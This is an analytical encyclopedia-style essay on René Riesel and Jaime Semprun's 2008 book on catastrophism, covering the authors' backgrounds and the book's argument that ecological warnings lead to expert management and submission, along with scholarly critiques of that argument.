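# Riesel and Semprun's critique of catastrophism and disaster management

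## The book, its authors and the French anti-industrial milieu

*Catastrophisme, administration du désastre et soumission durable*, known in English as *Catastrophism, disaster management and sustainable submission*, is a short book of social criticism by two French writers, René Riesel and Jaime Semprun. The Éditions de l'Encyclopédie des Nuisances, a small Paris publishing house, brought it out in 2008. Riesel and Semprun accept that industrial society is ruining the world, but they object to what they call catastrophism, in which experts, states and the media describe a coming catastrophe and at the same time prescribe how to behave. They argue that catastrophism teaches people to accept, and before long to ask for, disaster management, which means running a ruined world through experts, rules and rationing so that industrial society can continue.

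### Editions and title

The text has thirty numbered sections after some preliminary clarifications, and the authors dated it April 2008. Citton's *La passion des catastrophes* (2009), an early academic notice, reviews it alongside Frédéric Neyrat's book on the biopolitics of catastrophes and François Walter's cultural history of them. In the same year the American magazine Fifth Estate printed excerpts in English (Riesel and Semprun, *Catastrophism*, 2009). Pepitas de Calabaza published a Spanish edition in 2011. The complete English version, which appeared on the radical website Libcom on 12 February 2012, was translated from that Spanish edition. Autonomies' *Jaime Semprun*, a page on another radical site, reproduces it with the authors' notes. Because the English is a translation of a translation, it is unwise to rely much on any single word in it. A note on the French Revolution has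 "realists" where the sense requires "royalists" (the Spanish *realistas* means both). *Décroissance*, the movement for a planned reduction of production and consumption that English speakers usually call degrowth, becomes "curtailment of economic growth".

The French title puns on *développement durable* (sustainable development), because *durable* means both "lasting" and "sustainable". *Soumission durable* is both a submission that will last and the submission that goes with sustainable development. Fifth Estate's translation, "Long-lasting Servitude", loses the pun, while Libcom's "sustainable submission" keeps the reference to sustainable development but loses the plain sense of "lasting". Riesel and Semprun use "lasting submission" to mean obedience that people come to want because their survival seems to need it.

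### Semprun and the Encyclopédie des Nuisances

Jaime Semprun (1947–2010) was an essayist and translator. In the 1970s he wrote on the Portuguese revolution and published *Précis de récupération*, a handbook of recuperation. This term, from the Situationist International, the small revolutionary group around Guy Debord, means the absorption of a critical idea by the order it attacked. In 1980 Semprun published *La Nucléarisation du monde*, a polemic against nuclear power. In 1984 he helped found the journal *Encyclopédie des Nuisances* and remained its main figure.

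The Encyclopédie des Nuisances group used *nuisances*, a stronger word in French than in English, for all the damage that industrial society does to nature, daily life and thought. English translators usually write "harmful phenomena". The group's journal ran to fifteen issues between 1984 and 1992, and from 1991 the group was also a publishing house. According to the introduction to the German edition of its text on genetically modified farming, *Bemerkungen zur genmanipulierten Landwirtschaft und der Erniedrigung*, the critique of progress became prominent only gradually. As it did, the group came to look more favourably on the possibilities that industrial development had cut off in older societies, and on writers whom a progress-minded left had dismissed.

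Riesel and Semprun quote passages from the journal in their notes to show that much of the 2008 argument had already appeared there. In 1988 the editors wrote that the deepest catastrophe was the resignation of the majority, who would not act on the causes of their suffering or even examine them. They predicted that rulers would soon speak in a terrorist tone, and that this would be easier because the facts really were terrifying. They added that a man with gangrene is in no position to "oppose the authoritarianism of amputation". With this comparison they granted that the disease was real and that the surgeon might be right to amputate, but emphasized that the patient could no longer discuss how he came to be ill.

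In 1990 the group issued an appeal to everyone who wanted to abolish harmful phenomena rather than merely manage them. It described the ecological state of emergency as a war economy, in which the state mobilises production for common interests it has defined itself, and as an economic war on any protest movement that might criticise this arrangement. By 1992 the group was criticising the environmental expert whose slogan was "Us or chaos", and the editors replied that the public would get "them and chaos".

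The critique was about twenty years old when the book appeared. The 1988 passage included a forecast that the collapse of guaranteed survival would shatter public apathy over the next few years. That did not happen, and by 2008 Riesel and Semprun no longer believed that knowledge of the damage leads people to revolt.

Semprun's best-known statement of this outlook is *L'Abîme se repeuple* (1997), where he treats the radical left as a vanguard of adaptation to modern life, a charge repeated in the 2008 book. *Remarks concerning recent declarations by a thinker of radicality* (2011), a hostile far-left blog post about Riesel's joining the group, accuses the publishers of repeating the same generalities in book after book. It also says they took advantage of growing opposition to harmful phenomena and gave it a radical tone merely by refusing to deal with institutions, parties or NGOs. The complaint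 about repetition has some merit, but the refusal was the substance of their position, since they held that experts and NGOs were helping to run what they claimed to oppose.

### Riesel, from May 1968 to the Montpellier trial

René Riesel took a less literary route. At seventeen he belonged to the Enragés, student agitators at Nanterre, outside Paris, and he then took part in the occupations of May 1968. Debord considered him the youngest and most promising of the Situationists but later expelled him, as he did almost every other member. Riesel then left to raise sheep in the eastern Pyrenees, and later farmed on the Méjean plateau in Lozère. *René Riesel*, Libcom's index of his writings, includes an early essay on workers' councils.

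Riesel explained the move in an interview with the newspaper Libération, Léauthier's *Submission is Advancing at a Frightful Speed* (2001). He said traditional farmers kept alive a memory of paths other than the industrial one, though he did not think they held wonderful values that had to be preserved at any price. In 1991 the founders of the Confédération paysanne, a left-wing farmers' union, sought him out. He became its national secretary in 1995 and left in March 1999, by then convinced he could do nothing more there.

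Riesel is best known for sabotaging genetically modified crops. He destroyed seed at a Novartis facility, which the biographical note in Fifth Estate's excerpts wrongly attributes to Monsanto. Earth First! Action Update's *French Farmers Destroy GE Maize* (1998) reports that on 8 January 1998 about a hundred members of the union entered a storage plant, found five tons of modified maize, and made it useless by mixing it with ordinary maize and wetting it. The ruling of France's highest court of appeal, as published by Revue générale du droit, places the plant at Nérac, in the south-west, and records a suspended sentence of eight months.

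In a second action, on 5 June 1999, Riesel and others, among them Indian farmers touring Europe in protest, destroyed experimental rice belonging to CIRAD, a public institute for agricultural research in developing countries. Riesel put the date into the full title of his trial book, *Aveux complets des véritables mobiles du crime commis au CIRAD* (a "full confession" of his motives). He chose a public target deliberately, telling Léauthier that he wanted "to shatter the myth that civic-controlled research could be regulated". Going on from Novartis to CIRAD showed that he objected to more than the profits of seed companies and opposed such research whether the laboratory was private or public.

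The trial opened in Montpellier on 8 February 2001. *Procès pour destruction du riz du CIRAD* (Inf'OGM, 2002) reports that the appeal court sentenced Riesel and his co-defendant José Bové, the best-known figure in the farmers' union, to six months in prison. The highest court upheld the convictions in November 2002. *Procès des arracheurs d'OGM* (Noisette, 2002) gives a total of fourteen months for the two actions, which matches the eight months from 1998 plus the new six. Riesel entered prison on 1 December 2003 and left on conditional release on 26 March 2004 (Inf'OGM, *Riesel sort de prison*, 2004). While he was in prison, Inf'OGM's notice *LIVRE* (2003) announced his third book, on how resistance to genetically modified crops had lost its character.

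The statements around the trial matter more for the 2008 book than the sentences do. In Encyclopédie des Nuisances' *In the name of reason* (2011), which the group first issued on 12 January 2001, its members called for an opposition that would openly declare itself anti-industrial. They had little patience with Bové, whose defence of quality produce they thought helped agribusiness to sell itself, or with Attac, an association campaigning for a tax on currency transactions. They also imagined what would happen if a run of technical failures took away the comforts of modern life. People would by then be weakened and without memory of any other way to live, and "to what new protectors will they turn?" On 9 February Riesel added, in a communiqué that Riesel and Semprun quote in 2008, that debating scientific or civic control of the collapse was like discussing table manners on the raft of the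 Medusa, the castaways' raft of Géricault's painting. (The English version has "the pool of Medusa", presumably because the Spanish *balsa* can mean either.)

### Industrial society and the sources of the critique

Riesel and Semprun use "industrial society" to mean the whole system of mass production, technology, state and expertise. In the Fifth Estate excerpts they also call this system capitalist, hierarchical and dependent on the market, but they think "industrial" names what is most general and most concrete about it. The anti-industrial critique holds that one must oppose the whole system, not only its capitalist ownership. A Marxist could hope that workers would take over the factories and put them to better use. Riesel and Semprun think the chance for that is long gone. They quote a Spanish trade unionist whom the novelist John Dos Passos met in a café during his travels of 1916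 to 1920. The trade unionist said that workers could have made the machine their slave had they seized the means of production while the system was "young and weak", but that every passing day made this harder.

Riesel and Semprun acknowledge that if the system is everywhere, as their broad definition implies, no particular place in it is the one to attack. In the Fifth Estate excerpts, they admit that without a working class whose position in production makes it revolutionary, it is hard to see how the system could end except by destroying itself, and that nobody can say what condition people would be in afterwards. They decline to offer a theory on this point because they do not think it is a theoretical question.

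Riesel and Semprun retain one Marxist concept, false consciousness, which is a mistaken understanding of one's situation that helps keep that situation in place. In 2008, others welcomed what they saw as growing ecological awareness, but Riesel and Semprun consider much of it an increase in false consciousness.

Riesel and Semprun also draw on several other writers. Their epigraph comes from Étienne de La Boétie, whose sixteenth-century *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* argued that rulers depend on the consent of those they rule. They take from him the question of why people consent, and they think the fear of extinction is a new reason to do so. From the philosopher Günther Anders they take the idea that the first nuclear weapons tests made the laboratory as large as the planet, so that nobody stands outside the experiment. They complain that experts have since co-opted this idea to justify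 managing the Earth as one would manage an experiment. Hannah Arendt wrote that totalitarian rulers tried to manufacture a human being whose only freedom lay in "preserving the species"; Riesel and Semprun fear that people on a devastated planet will demand this condition for themselves. They take the phrase "transitional totalitarianisms" from Lewis Mumford, the American historian of technology, and use it for the dictatorships of the last century, which in their view left a bureaucracy behind them.

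Riesel and Semprun took both ideas and a style from the Situationists. Debord's *The Society of the Spectacle* opens by describing modern life as an immense accumulation of spectacles, and they rewrite the line, replacing "spectacles" with "catastrophes". But they criticise the Situationists for sharing the left's faith in progress, and mock them for printing praise of a model city with rooftop airports and a fine view of the motorway. Riesel had gone further, telling Léauthier that opposition could no longer reorganise itself on the basis of Situationist theory, and that Debord in his later years had retreated into a conspiracy theory that reduced everything to deception.

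### May 1968 and its heirs

Sections XXVI to XXVIII, near the end of the book, criticise the legacy of May 1968, a revolt in which Riesel took part. Riesel and Semprun admire the movement for having no leaders and for refusing both the state and negotiation. They blame the leftist groups that followed for helping to modernise the society it had attacked. In their account, the groups' sectarianism and play-acting at civil war put a generation off subversion. When their politics collapsed, the former militants, above all the Maoists, took up a cult of personal liberation that suited the new consumer market. They had also trained their student recruits in flexibility and in handling people, skills that business would soon want. Riesel and Semprun concede that France's modernisation, well advanced under de Gaulle, would probably have happened anyway. They extend the charge to later movements.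 They acknowledge that feminism and gay rights fought old oppressions but accuse them of serving conformity, and they think the anti-globalisation protesters only want the welfare state back. These sections are more testimony and invective than history, with hardly any evidence of who did what, but they explain why Riesel and Semprun expected so little from the environmental left of 2008.

### An earlier attack on catastrophism

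Riesel and Semprun's attack on catastrophism had a precedent in these circles, Dréan's *Contribution à la critique du catastrophisme* (2005). Dréan took as his motto Hobbes's remark that fear is the passion least likely to make people break the law. He argued that when disaster jolts people out of their routine, they are stunned, then panic, and nearly always end up looking for scapegoats and asking the state for more protection. He saw it as a sign of the times that the ENA, the school for France's senior civil servants, had put on its syllabus the philosopher Hans Jonas, who had recommended fear as a guide to responsibility towards the future.

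Dréan also complained of radicals charmed by a post-Situationist ideology converted to environmentalism, which looks like a dig at the Encyclopédie des Nuisances or its neighbours. He shares the contempt that Riesel and Semprun expressed in 2008 for Jean-Pierre Dupuy, the French philosopher who urged people to think in the shadow of a future catastrophe. But they disagree about Anders. Dréan counts him among those who try to frighten people into awareness, and quotes against him a remark from the 1970s that the world must first be preserved and only then transformed. Riesel and Semprun dismiss Dupuy as a rehash of "the most obsolete Anders", which implies that they thought the rest of Anders worth keeping.

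## What the authors mean by catastrophism, and why it is not denial

The word "catastrophe" came into general French use from the theatre, where it meant the final turn of a plot. Citton traces "catastrophism" to eighteenth-century earth science, where it meant a theory of sudden upheavals rather than slow change. Philosophers today often use the term without meaning it as a criticism. Guillin (2020), in *Penser dans la perspective du pire*, applies it to discourse that turns the habit of expecting the worst into a description, a judgement and a call to act. By that standard Riesel and Semprun are catastrophists too, and they admit that people have often called them that.

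Riesel and Semprun use the word more narrowly, though they never define it formally. They call an account of disaster catastrophist when it treats the future as something experts can calculate, places the worst of the disaster ahead of us, and draws from it rules for how everyone should live. They call the official version propaganda for "planned survival". They also think catastrophists are believers in progress who have lost their optimism. Like earlier progressives, catastrophists believe that science can master all the conditions of life, and that individuals have to accept a collective discipline for this to work. Catastrophism comes partly from officials, but it also arises spontaneously in an anxious society, among people who hope stricter controls will save them.

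### Denial, careerism and the saving collapse

Riesel and Semprun say plainly that the ecological crisis is real. They criticize a group of fellow radicals who call it a decoy, spread by rulers to justify a state of emergency. These radicals reason that because the media make propaganda for the existing order and now report the crisis at length, the crisis must be a fiction. Riesel and Semprun compare this with the reasoning of certain Holocaust deniers, who argued that because capitalist democracies used Nazi horrors in their postwar propaganda, the gas chambers must have been staged. They think both groups wanted to protect a theory. The radicals want a revolution that takes over the industrial system, which would be worth less to them on a ruined planet.

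The comparison is brutal but the logic is sound, because a government can use a fact as propaganda. The same logic limits Riesel and Semprun's case, since showing that a state benefits from a warning does not show whether the state's remedy would work.

They also reject the idea that experts inflate the dangers to advance their careers. They suspect that most of the people who issue appeals to "humanity" dream of a leadership post somewhere, but they do not infer that the data are wrong. They decline to quibble over details because the scientific community has confirmed the essentials. They object instead that the experts describe too little. They consider the total catastrophe described in the reports only "a fragment of the real catastrophe", which also includes the general resignation that the Encyclopédie des Nuisances described in 1988.

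Other radicals look forward to the catastrophe. Michel Bounan's *La folle histoire du monde* (2006) ends with insurrection becoming a matter of life and death in the most polluted regions. The revolts spread and produce a purified humanity with a new consciousness. *The Coming Insurrection* (2007), an anonymous French tract, treats the breakdown of social ties as an opportunity, on the grounds that gangs formed in the chaos will join into communes. Riesel and Semprun find milder versions of this hope among degrowth writers who speak of a "pedagogy of catastrophes", and among Marxists who expect capitalism to destroy itself and leave the way clear. They trace the idea to the Situationist Raoul Vaneigem. In 1967 he recalled that the dogs in Pavlov's laboratory had lost their conditioning in a flood, and asked whether a great social upheaval would do any less for people. Vaneigem at least expected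 a fight for freedom to bring about the miracle, while his successors rely on necessity.

Riesel and Semprun object that the survivors of a collapse would be people shaped by industrial society, who depend on its machinery for everything. They advise anyone who hopes for better to look at the Middle East, where ecological ruin and clan loyalties already coexist. This example is weak evidence, but the burden of proof lies with those who promise that misery will improve people. Gillouard (2020), in *L'éthique en temps de catastrophe*, raises a similar objection to the collapsologists, French writers who since 2015 have forecast the end of industrial civilisation. The collapsologists hope that collapse will remove the sources of power and make people equal again, and he thinks this encourages them to wait passively for what political work has failed to achieve.

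### The five schools

In section XVIII, Riesel and Semprun sort catastrophist accounts of the future into five schools. The school of global warming has the most followers and the most media support. They call its message tranquillising, because it traces many dangers to a single cause, greenhouse gases. People who believe it are ready to accept green taxes, nuclear power, geo-engineering (deliberate intervention in the planet's climate), rationing, and emissions credits, which air passengers buy as sinners once bought indulgences. The school of resource depletion counts what remains of oil, water, farmland and biodiversity, and calls on the state, industry and good citizens to create a more austere society.

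The school of pollution consists of specialists who document the effects of farm chemicals, hormone disruptors, radiation and much else, but seldom look beyond their own fields. Their public becomes obsessed with its own health, buys organic food and supplements, and so avoids seeing the wider damage. Riesel and Semprun give the example of Naples, the capital of a region famous for toxic dumps run by the Camorra, where the city council banned smoking in public parks in November 2007, a day before Verona did the same.

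The school of chaos studies wars, failing states and the spread of weapons. Riesel and Semprun treat it with more respect than the others, because its writers do not pretend that the great ecological crises will unfold in peace. They think few people listen to this school because it offers no solution.

Riesel and Semprun say they will pass quickly over the apocalyptic school, and give it two sentences. This school speculates that humanity may be annihilated, and its model is still nuclear war. The two write that Jean-Pierre Dupuy, as a salaried philosopher, may have an interest in keeping up his tedious commentary on the subject. But they think the school influences people mainly through a vague image of a horrifying end, which the culture industry's fictions reinforce. This image gives the most common kind of resignation the mood of a condemned man who has won a reprieve and means to enjoy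 the day. People who feel that their lives have been unexpectedly extended are readier to accept things as they are.

This passage describes a mood, not the likelihood of extinction. The book's first sentence refers to a "final extinction" towards which industrial society is dragging us, so Riesel and Semprun are not dismissing the possibility. Gillouard has a related worry about Pierre-Henri Castel, a philosopher and psychoanalyst who asked his readers in 2018 to suppose that the last human being is closer to them in time than Columbus is. Castel imagines that the rich and powerful, once they are sure the end is coming, will enjoy their privileges while they can. Gillouard asks why everybody else would not do the same.

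Some of the five schools fit the definition of catastrophism better than others. Followers of the warming and depletion schools tell people how to live, and readers of the pollution experts impose rules on themselves. But the school of chaos prescribes nothing, and the apocalyptic school, as Riesel and Semprun describe it, makes people shrug. Shrugging could be called submission, but it differs from obeying an expert.

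### A disaster that has already happened

The argument against catastrophism has three premises: that the disaster has already happened and forecasts hide it, that knowing about the damage does not lead people to revolt, and that people cannot understand what industrial society has done through models made with its own tools.

Riesel and Semprun argue that the real denial lies in presenting as threats "what is in fact a present reality", as committed catastrophists do when they accuse a calm public of denial. This reality includes pollution and toxic chemicals, as well as the way people work and submit to management. They think the worst destruction is in people's minds. Campaigners often say that giving everyone an average American life would take six or seven Earths, but Riesel and Semprun think the real disaster is that most of the world wants such a life. They think no statistics are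 needed to prove the disaster, since it is enough to breathe city air "or to watch a group of sports fans".

Present harm and future risk can coexist. Guillin borrows Michel Puech's term "slow catastrophe" for environmental changes that people live through over a long period, and Citton likewise treats catastrophe as an ongoing process that breaks out here and there in accidents. On this view, a forecast describes a later stage of the same process and need not hide the earlier one.

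The premise works better as a claim about attention. Gillouard finds that collapsologists tend to treat present destruction as a sign of the real catastrophe to come, so their readers prepare themselves and their families and neglect people who are already suffering. Citton quotes the historian François Walter's figure that 99 per cent of people affected by natural disasters in the 1990s lived outside North America and Europe. A European who thinks of catastrophe as something in the future overlooks nearly all of them. But the premise does not hold for every catastrophist, since by Riesel and Semprun's own account the pollution experts record effects that anyone can already observe.

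Their evidence is a bigger weakness. To illustrate a disaster too slow to notice, Citton quotes Montesquieu's *Persian Letters* (1721), which describes depopulation as the most terrible catastrophe ever to strike the world, so gradual that hardly anyone has seen it. He concedes in a note that this depopulation was purely imaginary. Contempt for sports fans is not evidence that the disaster is already here, a claim that needs checking as much as a forecast does.

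### Knowledge without revolt

Riesel and Semprun write that for over fifty years, the people who described the damage expected knowledge of it to change something. Some hoped for government reform, others for a new way of life or a revolution. The Encyclopédie des Nuisances shared this hope, but Riesel and Semprun have since abandoned it and now think better knowledge has helped people adapt. Secrecy does not explain why knowledge failed to bring change, since France adopted its nuclear programme in public and anyone who wanted a fair idea of what it involved could get one without advanced training in physics.

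They support this by comparing opposition to two nuclear projects. In 1977 a large crowd demonstrated at Malville, in south-eastern France, against Superphénix, a fast-breeder nuclear reactor. By 2008 they could not imagine a demonstration of that size against ITER, the international fusion experiment, though they considered it even more senseless. People knew more about ecological damage than in 1977 but protested less. Riesel and Semprun explain that France in the seventies still felt the effects of May 1968, and they conclude that "the taste for freedom, is a factor of knowledge, and not the reverse".

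The comparison suggests that information is not enough to make people revolt, but it does not show that the love of freedom produces knowledge. For that, Riesel and Semprun would need evidence about what the rebels of the seventies knew and how they came to know it, and they offer none. They also mention peasant uprisings in industrialising countries, but these show only that people can revolt without the ecological awareness that NGOs want to bring them. Riesel and Semprun also set a very high standard for revolt, since they count a person who reads about warming and then campaigns for a carbon tax as one more case of adaptation.

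Research on climate communication gives them some support. In a review of Luc Semal's *Face à l'effondrement* (2019), Bello and Tasset report that researchers in this field are often wary of catastrophist messages and the fear they may arouse. Semal, a political scientist, takes the opposite view and argues that ecological catastrophism can act as a "democratic spur" and help people prepare together for material disruption. In his thesis, *Militer à l'ombre des catastrophes*, he had compared the French degrowth movement with Britain's Transition Towns, with particular attention to the catastrophist side of both. According to UP' Magazine's summary of *Face à l'effondrement*, he holds that the prospect of collapse need not lead to talk of sacrifice and can make a group rethink its practices and political projects.

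The two findings are compatible. Semal studied people who had already joined a movement, so his work cannot show how the same message affects people who did not join. But it does count against the claim in section XV that almost nobody refuses the ban on freedom contained in the catastrophist scenarios. Academic opinion on this is divided. In *Le catastrophisme écologique contre la démocratie*, Chollet and Felli argue that catastrophist images of the future, especially of the climate, produce antidemocratic positions, and they want to replace these images with a different conception of the future.

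The observation that knowledge has not been enough is now fairly common. *La quête des Lumières vertes* (2026), a note by the French think tank Institut Avant-garde, begins with the fires of July 2026, which burned thousands of hectares and forced hundreds of thousands of people from their homes, while scientists on television complained angrily that the UN's climate panel had said it all in its first report thirty-six years earlier. The note concludes that the diagnosis was always available but that political ecology lacks a convincing story. Riesel and Semprun would presumably have seen a more convincing story as more effective propaganda.

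Gillouard arrives at a more modest and more plausible version of Riesel and Semprun's premise. He thinks the prospect of catastrophe moves only people who already recognise a duty towards the beings it threatens. He agrees with them that some commitment has to come before the knowledge can have any effect but, unlike them, he thinks the knowledge then adds to the motive, especially when people see the catastrophe as already under way and its outcome as still open.

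### What models can grasp

In Section XII, Riesel and Semprun say that modellers favour whatever they can measure, count only that as knowledge, and then treat the model as more real than the life people actually lead. They consider the gloomy forecasts of 2008 as illusory as the rosy ones of the 1950s. Scientists, they write, know "nothing certain" about oil reserves, population trends, or the timing and precise effects of climate change. They add that this uncertainty does not make the disaster any less overwhelming.

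A note from 1999 gives the reasoning. Experimental science depends on keeping the controlled laboratory separate from the confusion of the world outside. Industry has mixed laboratory products into everything, so no untouched nature is left for comparison and nobody can separate causes from effects.

On global warming, later evidence goes against Riesel and Semprun. In *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) checked models published between 1970 and 2007 against the warming that followed. A projection can fail because the model gets the physics wrong or because its makers misjudged future forcing, the warming or cooling influence of greenhouse gases and other outside factors. Hausfather and colleagues therefore made one comparison of temperature change over time and another that allowed for the mismatch between projected and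 actual forcing. With that allowance, 14 of the 17 projections fell within the uncertainty range of the observations. All these models predate the book, so its remark about the timing of climate change was already too sweeping in 2008.

RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, welcomed the result but noted that real uncertainty remains about climate sensitivity, the amount of warming that a given rise in carbon dioxide will cause. A later RealClimate post found that the newer CMIP6 models gave too wide a range of sensitivities, and its author wanted official projections to exclude values that other evidence rules out.

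Hausfather and colleagues tested only projections of global average surface temperature. They did not test predictions about oil reserves, population or the combined effects of thousands of pollutants, and the 1999 argument is strongest on those subjects. Scientists did not need an untouched second Earth to test temperature projections, because they could make a projection and wait. The need to correct for forcing partly supports Riesel and Semprun, since forcing depends heavily on how much people burn, and they thought no model could calculate human conduct.

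The premise is also hard to reconcile with the rejection of denial. Riesel and Semprun accept the catalogue of damage because scientists have confirmed it, but they call the scientists' instruments as dubious as the world those instruments helped to build. They try to resolve this by saying that "a little esthetic sense" is enough to judge where development leads, and that artists and writers were the first to recoil from the new world. Esthetic sense may be enough to judge a motorway through a valley, but nobody can see carbon dioxide or use taste to work out why the climate is warming.

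### Dupuy and the certain catastrophe

In section XVI, Riesel and Semprun quote the historian Jacob Burckhardt, who thought that knowing the future would confuse all desire and effort, because people act freely only when they act "blindly". Jean-Pierre Dupuy thinks nearly the reverse, that the trouble is people's failure to believe in a catastrophe even when they have every reason to know it is coming. His example, as Gillouard explains, is the philosopher Henri Bergson, to whom the First World War seemed both probable and impossible until the day it broke out. Hans Jonas relies on fear, but Dupuy answers that nobody fears what they regard as one possibility among others.

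Dupuy's remedy, set out in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), is to think about time differently. People normally picture the future as a branching path that depends on how they act. In what Dupuy calls the time of the project, they treat the future as fixed regardless of what they do, although their actions still cause it. He takes the idea from French economic planning, in which officials sought a desirable image of the future that was credible enough to prompt the actions that would bring it about. Dupuy instead wants an image catastrophic enough to repel people and credible enough to make them prevent it, "barring an accident".

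The last words avoid a contradiction. If people succeed in preventing a fixed future, it was not fixed. Dupuy's fixed future therefore contains an accident that must happen sooner or later, but that constant vigilance can postpone indefinitely. The model is nuclear deterrence, which on this view works because nobody can be sure that it will work.

Gillouard objects that Dupuy's method suits sudden disasters that start with an error, such as a nuclear accident, whereas warming comes from the everyday working of the whole economy, with no single error to put off. He also objects that a catastrophe people can postpone for ever is in practice one they can avoid, which brings back the plural futures Dupuy wanted to exclude. He cites the degrowth writer Serge Latouche, who calls the theory a method of governance.

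Riesel and Semprun could have criticized Dupuy at length for taking state planning as his model for saving the world. Instead they mention his salary, though they had refused to dismiss experts as careerists. They never answer the problem he starts from, that people know about the danger and do not act, which is close to their own second premise. Dupuy attributes this to disbelief. Riesel and Semprun attribute it to a lost taste for freedom, but give no reason to prefer their explanation. They also don't show that his approach leads to resignation, which he was trying to prevent and which they trace mainly to popular fiction. Finally, they don't say what to do about a disaster that has not happened yet, such as a nuclear war, which people have to act on while it is still only a forecast.

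## How warnings of disaster lead to expert management and submission

Riesel and Semprun's book contains a political argument, though they never set it out step by step. In their account, experts describe the future in a way that leaves people nothing to do but obey. Only states and large organisations can carry out the remedies, so the experts who gave the warning end up as managers. Anxious people then ask for the rules themselves. The new management cannot stabilise anything, but it silences criticism for as long as it lasts.

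### The crossroads argument

Marxists used to say that humanity had to choose between socialism and barbarism. In section XVII, Riesel and Semprun argue that catastrophist experts now use the same device, offering a choice between saving industrial civilisation and collapsing into chaos. They call it a trick because the experts claim both that humanity can choose its future, acting as one person once experts have informed it, and that iron laws govern that future, so that anyone who ignores them will die. The experts' fears are therefore "in reality nothing but orders", since people can only choose whether to obey.

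Riesel and Semprun's example is an official pamphlet for children, whose readers promised to sort their rubbish, report leaks, tell their parents about water restrictions and stop them smoking in dry scrub. Riesel and Semprun expect such children to denounce their friends and families to a green police. They say that this is hardly an extrapolation, but it is a large one from promises like these.

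The two claims are compatible. A doctor who tells a patient to give up smoking or die assumes both that the disease follows laws and that the patient can still choose. The crossroads image is flawed because it allows only two choices. A forecast of warming does not settle whether a country should build reactors, ration petrol or give up most flying, or who should pay. An expert who presents one of these policies as if it followed from the forecast is giving an order, and Riesel and Semprun are right to object. But many people warn of disaster without presenting a policy this way.

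It is also hard to see who obeyed the warnings. Riesel and Semprun mock the deadlines, pointing out that for nearly forty years experts had been giving the world ten years to change course. In 1992 some 1,600 scientists, 102 of them Nobel laureates, warned that only decades remained. Since then, yearly global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half. Riesel and Semprun themselves say that appeals to "humanity" are really meant for governments, and governments mostly ignored the warnings.

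### The bureaucracy of experts

Riesel and Semprun think experts gain power through the remedies they propose, since only a stronger state can ration fuel or rebuild an energy system. They also hold that expertise is statist in its methods, because experts prize impersonal knowledge, above all statistics, which absolutist Prussia made the science of government. They call the experts who lecture politicians "Jesuits of the State", and accept that these experts sincerely believe they are working for everyone's survival.

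Section XX traces the history of this bureaucracy. Early in the twentieth century, Jan Machajski and Robert Michels observed a new class of officials forming inside the workers' movement, and in Russia this class took power. The New Deal brought economic planning to the United States. After 1945 planners organised growth in most rich countries, and in the 1970s some of them, frightened by the results, proposed stopping growth. Riesel and Semprun quote Pierre Souyri, a French Marxist who died in 1979. He predicted that capitalism would use ecological alarm to make people accept the sacrifices needed for a new round of investment in energy, mining and recycling. Environmentalists inside the institutions supplied the technical arguments, and NGOs trained enthusiastic young specialists who wanted more laws.

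Riesel and Semprun deny that the change of personnel is a conspiracy, because it happens in full view. But they decline to describe the networks involved, saying that it would be tiresome and that they are not writing a sociology of organisations. Their claim that the people who warn become the people who manage is sociological, and without an account of the networks it rests on anecdotes. They also weaken the claim by mentioning that the most reasonable climatologists reject geo-engineering because nobody can predict its effects, since these climatologists warned of the danger and then opposed the most ambitious scheme for managing it.

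There is better support for a weaker claim, that experts have a great deal of influence over what people accept as an argument, though this falls short of the power to give orders. A survey of disaster research in the French review La Vie des idées describes the sociologist Ulrich Beck's view that modern critics of science have to rely on science, as ecologists do when they argue from biology. Riesel and Semprun make the same point when they complain about radicals who denounce technology and then use the experts' data to justify themselves.

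### Lester Brown's wartime economy

Riesel and Semprun's main example is Lester Brown, the American environmentalist who founded the Worldwatch Institute. In *Plan B 2.0* (2006), Brown called for a mobilisation like that of 1942, when the United States stopped making private cars and used the factories to build tanks and aircraft. He concluded that a country could rebuild its economy within months if it was convinced of the need. He also noted that the war economy had been temporary, while the new one would have to be permanent, and Riesel and Semprun seize on this difference.

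Brown is useful to Riesel and Semprun because he is frank. They quote him calling for more government rather than more oil and promising that economic progress will continue. He estimates the income lost when mercury damages the intelligence of unborn children at 8.7 billion dollars. Riesel and Semprun call him an almost perfect "ecolocrat" who admires wartime rationing and central command, from a period when industry was supplying a vast massacre. They note that Latouche, the leading French advocate of degrowth, quotes Brown with approval while warning his readers against ecofascism.

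Riesel and Semprun are right that Brown aims to save industrial society with the methods that helped to build it. But they assume without argument that a permanent change in industry requires permanent wartime controls. A country could replace coal with wind power for good and still lift the controls it used to do so. No American government has carried out Brown's plan, and the wartime precedent is mixed. The government ended the last food rationing within two years of the war's end, but employers still deduct income tax from wages under a system that dates from 1943.

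### Nuclear power and the repair business

The return of nuclear power is a stronger example. Riesel and Semprun observe that catastrophists had come to list reactors more often as a remedy than as a danger. Électricité de France, the state power company, used the ruined ecology of Easter Island to advertise the energy sources of tomorrow. The scientist James Lovelock and others argued that it was irresponsible to keep debating nuclear power while China opened a coal-fired power station every week. People could argue this simply by being realistic about what industrial society required, without being in the industry's pay. Riesel and Semprun call nuclear power's share of total energy "derisory", even in France. This is an odd word for a country whose reactors generate about two thirds of its electricity, although electricity is only part of the energy it uses. Still, warnings about the climate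 helped restore the reputation of an industry that many ecologists had at first opposed.

Riesel and Semprun also describe repairing damage as a business opportunity. They cite an "American manager", as the English version calls Condoleezza Rice, who described the December 2004 tsunami as a marvellous opportunity shortly before she became secretary of state. The head of the utility company Suez called ecological building "a formidable growth opportunity". Keynes had suggested that a government could create work by paying people to dig holes and fill them in, and Riesel and Semprun remark that industry has already dug the holes. They expected the financial crisis to speed up this turn to repair. They also blamed the American housing crash partly on the end of cheap oil, despite their own doubts about how much anyone knew about oil reserves.

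None of this is evidence that a warning is false, as Riesel and Semprun accept when they reject denial, but it may be a reason not to act on the warning in the way proposed by the people who issued it. When a company that sells a remedy also helps to define the danger, other people should look for the remedies it left out. They still have to compare the remedies, and one can be worth adopting even if somebody profits from it, as plumbers did from replacing lead pipes.

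### Submission from below

Riesel and Semprun think that people accept most of this without being forced. In section XXV they write that people feel powerless and anxious and want the protection of the group, and so produce a uniformity of opinion that looks like the work of a thought police. They argue that under totalitarian regimes most people recognised coercion for what it was and only party members had to believe that they had chosen it, whereas now everybody has to believe this. A good citizen must be healthy, up to date and online, and help to save the planet. They quote Latouche, who asked who could possibly be in favour of climate change or the destruction of the ozone layer.

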